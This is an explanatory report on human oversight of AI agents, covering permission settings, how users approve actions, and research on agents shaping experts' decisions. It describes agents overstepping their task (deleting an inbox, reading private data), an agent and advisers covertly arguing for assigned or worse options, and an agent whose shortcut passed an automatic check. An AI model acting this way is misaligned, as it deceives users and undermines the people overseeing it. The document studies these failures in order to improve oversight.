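Yan's participants seem to have treated reading private data as a serious step. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 22 refused to let the assistant read bank transactions, 22 refused to let it read private messages, and 22 refused to let it permanently delete the timesheet. Designers should therefore treat disclosure as irreversible when they set permissions, even if no record changes. The safest control for data the task does not need is to deny access before the agent reads any of it.

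The chance to undo an agent's error can expire before anyone notices the error. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, a deleted Gmail message stays in the trash for 30 days. In accounts that an organisation manages, an administrator then has another 25 days to restore it. After that, the message can't be recovered.

People often don't notice that an email is gone until they need it. Suppose a user is equally likely to notice a wrongly deleted email on any given day, and takes *m* days on average. The chance that she notices only after 30 days is about e^(−30/*m*), which is 5% if she takes 10 days on average and 37% if she takes 30. Users may never notice some errors. For example, programmers missed most of the hidden defects in an agent's code.

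Undoing a change also does not undo what people did because of it. If the itinerary has had the wrong day on it for a week, the user can correct it in seconds, but she may already have turned down another meeting because of the error.

Reversibility is still a good starting point for dividing authority, provided that users have enough time to notice a mistake and undo it, and that the action hasn't revealed anything to someone who shouldn't know it. Developers can often meet the first condition by changing the agent's tools. If an agent can archive emails but not delete them, they all stay in the account and the user can restore them at any time. If Yue's agent had worked this way, it could still have emptied her inbox while she ran to the computer, but she could have recovered every message.

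## If the user has the final say, is the decision still the user's?

If an agent asks before every irreversible action, the user has formal authority, because no such action happens unless she agrees. But the agent may still influence the choice more than she does. In the itinerary example, if the agent shows her only the 07:00 flight and points out that it is cheap, she will probably accept it. She would probably also accept the 10:30 if the agent showed her only that flight and pointed out that she could sleep longer. She has the final say in both cases, but the agent's preference determines which flight she takes.

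Researchers can estimate an agent's influence on users' decisions by randomly assigning which option the agent favours for each of many users, then comparing the users' choices. They need many users because nobody can observe what a single user would have chosen if the agent had favoured something else.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

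### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to extend it or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, and the analysts had three other choices to make as well:

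- **Measure:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- **Method:** comparing how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or comparing the farms directly and adjusting for their differences
- **Farms covered:** only those that had enrolled, or the whole membership
- **Weighting:** counting every farm equally, or giving more weight to farms that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), another Chinese account, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, so together they could determine whether the service met the board's target.

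KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the sessions, reports that participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip set the agent's preferred recommendation. No participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views.

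On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Some of this agreement could be chance, because someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. Suppose that a share *s* of choices follow the agent, whichever side it takes, and that the rest would be the same regardless. The agreement rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals 86% when *s* = 72%, assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.

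The same 72 is among the four effects that the researchers had registered in advance that they would estimate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference.

| What the agent's preference affected | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose in the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
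| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched sides 60% of the time. This was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, so about 7% must have switched when it agreed.

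The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation, and neither of the last two results is statistically significant. But each person made only one recommendation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent may also have had little left to influence by then. If an analyst estimates a gain of 6% and the board wants 4%, the estimate largely determines the recommendation.

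In a further analysis that they had not registered, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each analyst had recommended extending or ending the service, using only the sides that coin flips had assigned to the agent on the four earlier decisions. The predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An approval prompt for the recommendation alone would therefore have come too late to give the analyst much influence over it.

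### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they had to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. Someone who has to justify a statistical method normally gives reasons for it, and may not think to mention where she heard them. People also learn most of their arguments from others, and can sincerely hold them. But these explanations are incomplete, because for most of the decisions the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed differently, and would probably have defended it just as readily.

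People also overlook influences on their judgement when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

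Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal how much it influenced them. This affects any organisation that treats a signature as proof of independent judgement. An analyst could truthfully report that she reviewed and agreed with every step, and her employer would still not know how much of the analysis came from the agent's preferences.

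### When following the agent is not a mistake

Researchers usually study overreliance using questions that have a right answer, and define it as accepting an AI system's wrong advice. That definition doesn't work here because both options were sound. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms loses little by accepting a good argument for one method, just as she might accept a colleague's.

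The agent may also have improved the analyses in other ways. Eleven analysts did the task without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But this group was small, and its members had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or experience.

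Still, the choice between statistically sound options can depend on what the client wants. Yield per hectare suits a cooperative that is short of land, and yield relative to costs suits one that is short of money. If the agent argues for one measure and the analyst accepts it, the board gets an answer to a question it didn't choose. The analyst could avoid this by asking the board what it means by productivity, but only if she notices that there is a choice.

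Deferring to the agent has larger consequences when many analysts use the same one. Researchers sometimes give one dataset to dozens of independent teams to see how much the answer depends on the method. If the teams agree, readers can be more confident in the result, but only because each team could have chosen a different method.

Suppose ten analysts, working without an agent, are each equally likely to choose either of two sound methods. The chance that at least eight choose the same one is about 11%. If they all use an agent that favours the same method, and each has an 86% chance of following it, that chance rises to 85%. The experts would look nearly unanimous to a reader, but their agreement would reflect one model's preference.

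Current agents seem to have such preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that this could create a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety research less independent.

### Would an ordinary agent be as persuasive?

The agent in the experiment had instructions to argue for one option, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An ordinary agent may favour the same option every time but still describe the alternative. The 91% figure indicates only that an ordinary agent has preferences and doesn't measure how strongly it argues for them.

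The analysts also had less reason to resist the agent than they would in many jobs. They knew their methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The client was fictional and the data synthetic, so nobody would lose money or question their choices later. Someone who has worked for a real cooperative for years would be more likely to have a view before the agent gives one. In the experiment, the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

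The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers who can see early data may, even unintentionally, choose an analysis that suits it. A different analysis probably would not have removed the 72-point effect, but the smaller results warrant more caution.

Having the final say may not protect people from an agent that recommends something bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional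 ones. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

Expertise might help more when an option is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided up the task and checked the agent's output closely, but they finished less.

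People use that kind of scrutiny to find errors, and the choices in Anthropic's experiment contained none. This may be why experience and education did not reliably reduce the agent's influence there, although a study of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference.

Searching conversations for signs of manipulation would probably not reveal this influence either. Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for cases where the AI might have fundamentally compromised a user's judgement, and found the potential for this in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. An honest argument for a reasonable statistical method would probably not count as such a case, even if thousands of analysts heard the same argument.

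### Feeling in control

Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. This suggests that people may not sense how little influence they have, and so may not ask for more when they need it.

People in all three groups of Yan's permission experiment also felt in control, even though those who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably from those of the other two groups either. The experiment had 113 participants, so small differences could have gone undetected.

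The people who wrote rules had some reason to feel in control, because they had personally approved most of the overreaching actions that ran. Their ratings may have reflected their formal authority, meaning how often they got to decide, rather than whether the assistant had stayed within its task. They also gave these ratings before seeing a final list of what the assistant had done. Seeing that list first might make people's sense of control more accurate, but Yan did not test this.

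A developer who surveys users about control could therefore get excellent scores for a design that protects them badly. They would learn more by planting some unnecessary actions and counting how many run, as Yan did, or by randomly varying the agent's advice and measuring how far users' choices follow it.

### Stating a view first, and other remedies

KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before prompting the agent. Anthropic's experiment offers some indirect evidence that this may help. Participants who had taken a side that the agent opposed kept it 40% of the time, whereas only 14% of choices across all the analytical decisions went against the agent. However, they still gave it up more often than not.

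Even the 40% may overstate the benefit, because participants decided for themselves whether to state a view, and those who did may have known or cared more about the choice. In a fair test, a random half of participants would write down their choice and reasons before the agent says anything. Some switching would be welcome, since a user who never changed her mind would gain nothing from advice. But in this experiment, coin flips decided which side had the better advocate, so the switches don't show that people were moving to better methods.

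The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best case for each option, but they did not test either idea. Palod and colleagues' experiment on exam questions offers only weak support for showing both sides. Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These instructions are easy to try but also untested.

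Telling users which methods the agent used is necessary but probably not enough. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, includes the methods used among the things researchers need to understand when they delegate data analysis. But Anthropic's participants could mostly recall which methods they had used, and the agent still swayed them.

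For data analysis, a more promising remedy would be to have the agent run every reasonable version of the analysis. Four choices with two options each make 16 combinations, which an agent could run quickly. If 15 of them show a gain above the board's target, it hardly matters which version the agent would have chosen. If only eight do, the analyst can tell the board that the answer depends on how the board defines productivity. She wouldn't have to resist a good argument, but she would still have to check that the agent hadn't left out an important alternative.

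Most everyday decisions don't allow this. A user flying to Berlin, for example, can't take both flights. But she could tell the agent what matters to her before it searches, and ask to see the best flight for each priority. If she cares only about getting there on time, she may be happy to let the agent choose.

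## How do regular users divide control with agents in daily work?

Many of the experiments described so far lasted about an hour, and the participants had little at stake. People who use agents every day have time to form habits. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Session records, a survey and interviews suggest that many regular users stop approving individual actions but try to keep control of the plan and the finished work.

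### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

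Automatic approvals and interruptions can rise together because automatic approval changes how users step in. In the itinerary example, a user who is asked to approve each action can refuse the 07:00 flight at the prompt, so she doesn't need to interrupt. If she has switched prompts off, she has to notice that the agent is about to book the flight and interrupt it.

This change probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If experience affected how often people use automatic approval but not how often they interrupt in either mode, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval to produce the 5% and 9% figures. Such a large difference seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in.

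Users who reached 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so these users had averaged about five or more sessions a day by the time Anthropic published the comparison in February.

Claude often stopped to ask as well. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops of each kind. The most common were:

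| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
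| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users supplied corrections or context in only about a third of interruptions. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to do so in about 3% of turns. The table doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and some of its questions may have come from product features such as planning mode.

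### What the records show about attention

An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. It is hard to tell whether anyone was watching an uninterrupted turn, because a user who read every line and one who was away would leave the same record. Half of all turns also lasted less than about 45 seconds, so users may reasonably have waited until the turn ended to check the result.

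Unlike Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the records also don't reveal how many mistakes people should have stopped but didn't.

Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. But Claude judged this too, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds.

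Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The records support the claim about friction, since many people stop approving actions individually once they know the product. They don't show that occasional interruptions protect those people as well as approving each action would.

### Rules that allow almost anything

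Users switch approval prompts off in a quarter of interactive sessions. Some users instead write rules that remove most of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either 48% or about 24% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the command line.

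A standing rule also outlasts the situation that led to it. A user may let the agent run any Python program during a tedious afternoon of testing, and the rule may still apply months later, when the agent is working on customer data.

Since Anthropic collected these figures, auto mode has become the usual default, and it suspends the broadest of these rules. New users can now hand over approvals without first getting tired of prompts, so the rise from 20% to 40% may not reflect how habits develop today.

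### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

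One reason may be that code changes are easier to check than commands. A developer can compare the old and new versions line by line, whenever she likes. When an agent asks to run a command, she has to predict what the command will do, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were also less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands.

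Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the approval habit came first, and people who approve actions freely may see more go wrong.

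The respondents also rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities. Just over half gave agents high autonomy for testing, compared with 34% for planning. But average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts agents with. For example, one developer might trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while a colleague does the opposite. Knowing who is using an agent therefore helps predict its autonomy more than knowing what kind of work it is doing, but neither predicts it well.

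One developer's habits can put a whole team's code at risk. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions agents may take without approval.

Developers usually intervened to keep the agent on task. Around two-thirds stepped in because the agent had misunderstood or was heading in the wrong direction, and half because it had changed more than they asked. Only about a third did so because it was about to run a risky command.

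The researchers also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to more than one:

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% |
| A clear view of what the agent is doing and why | 35% |
| Limits on what it can access or do | 34% |
| Ways to undo mistakes or contain the damage | 19% |

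59% of the answers mentioned at least one of the last three. A more capable model would not satisfy these developers if they still couldn't see what it had done or limit what it could access.

The respondents were volunteers who used Claude Code more than any other agent, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. They described their own habits and may have remembered them wrongly. To remove careless and fraudulent answers, the researchers excluded anyone recruited through social media or referrals who finished in under 13 minutes. This removed about two-thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed earlier checks, possibly including some genuine ones. The main results pointed in the same direction among people recruited through a paid survey platform. Approving an action without close review can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless,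 so the 61% is not a count of mistakes.

### Planning first and checking afterwards

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, FAccT 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Instead of approving each step, the developers set limits and instructions in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

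These users rarely watched their agents closely. Many divided large tasks into small ones that an agent could finish quickly and users could easily test afterwards, which may be why they saw little need to monitor each run. In the later survey, 57% said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. The difference could reflect longer tasks, different people or a looser idea of watching.

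Catching an error midway did not always help. One developer gave the agent the right information, but that did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Reviewing the result was the most common form of oversight, but it was hard work. Developers understood code the agent wrote less well than their own. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

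Users took shortcuts when checking agents' work. Some skimmed the code for anything odd, and some trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar tools, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This comparison can catch some random errors, but it helps much less if both agents tend to make the same mistake.

They also supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another read and approved every line of code for serious projects. This seems a sensible way to use limited time, as long as the demonstration code doesn't later become the product.

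Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the agents' running costs mattered little to most of them. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the difficulties to be worse for people with less experience.

### More work than anyone can read

Even a conscientious user runs out of time if her agents produce enough. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. The study combined company records, usage data, surveys and calendars with 17 interviews, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻).

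Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post, gives the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, but someone or something has to decide which parts do.

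Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This puts pressure on people to check less. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes between questions. A user who takes two minutes to answer can keep six agents busy. If she takes five minutes to read the work properly before answering, she can keep only three busy.

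Waiting is not necessarily a problem, though. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may be a much smaller problem than a mistake its user was too rushed to notice.

Agents can also waste users' attention by making every request sound equally urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they are bleeding. Some staff have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's work. These methods save attention, but they also let a model determine what a person sees. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

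Anthropic makes the agents, and one employee there described an "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Most workplaces are probably not this extreme, but supervising agents already tires people elsewhere. In the survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

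### A correct number from the wrong method

More time would not be enough if users didn't know what to look for. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

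Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages start counting at zero and others at one. A researcher explained that if an agent moves data between two such languages without adjusting, every label will be one video frame off. The program will still run without an error, and the graph will look plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four requirements:

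- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it is likely to fail
- observation of its steps as well as its result
- control over what it does and what it can reach
- timely intervention, before a small error causes larger ones

The last depends on the other three. A pause button would not have helped with the fly task unless someone knew that the agent should treat each fly separately and could see that it hadn't. Users also need more than a complete log to observe what agents are doing. In an example that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

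The laboratory was testing agents on prepared tasks, not relying on them for new findings, so the study shows how errors can stay hidden but not how often they do in ordinary research. This study and the interviews with developers are not fully independent, because Passi worked on both.

### Who should answer for the agent's mistakes

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control", because they could approve important actions, take over from the agent or stop it. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible without giving them what they need to supervise an agent. Users can then become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In the developer survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

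This objection is strongest when an employer chooses the agent, sets the deadlines and then blames the employee who clicked "approve", and weaker when someone picks her own agent and switches off every safeguard. Users also know things that no developer or employer could, such as which Friday meeting the user in the itinerary example wanted to move.

Passi and Singh accept that users are needed to oversee agents, but want the companies that build agents and the organisations that adopt them to share the work. Builders could let a user click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Organisations could keep records of what agents do, give staff time and training to review them, and specify who may stop an agent or withdraw its access. For the Berlin trip, the employer could also restrict the agent to refundable fares, so that a user who was too busy to check the booking could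 still cancel it for a refund.
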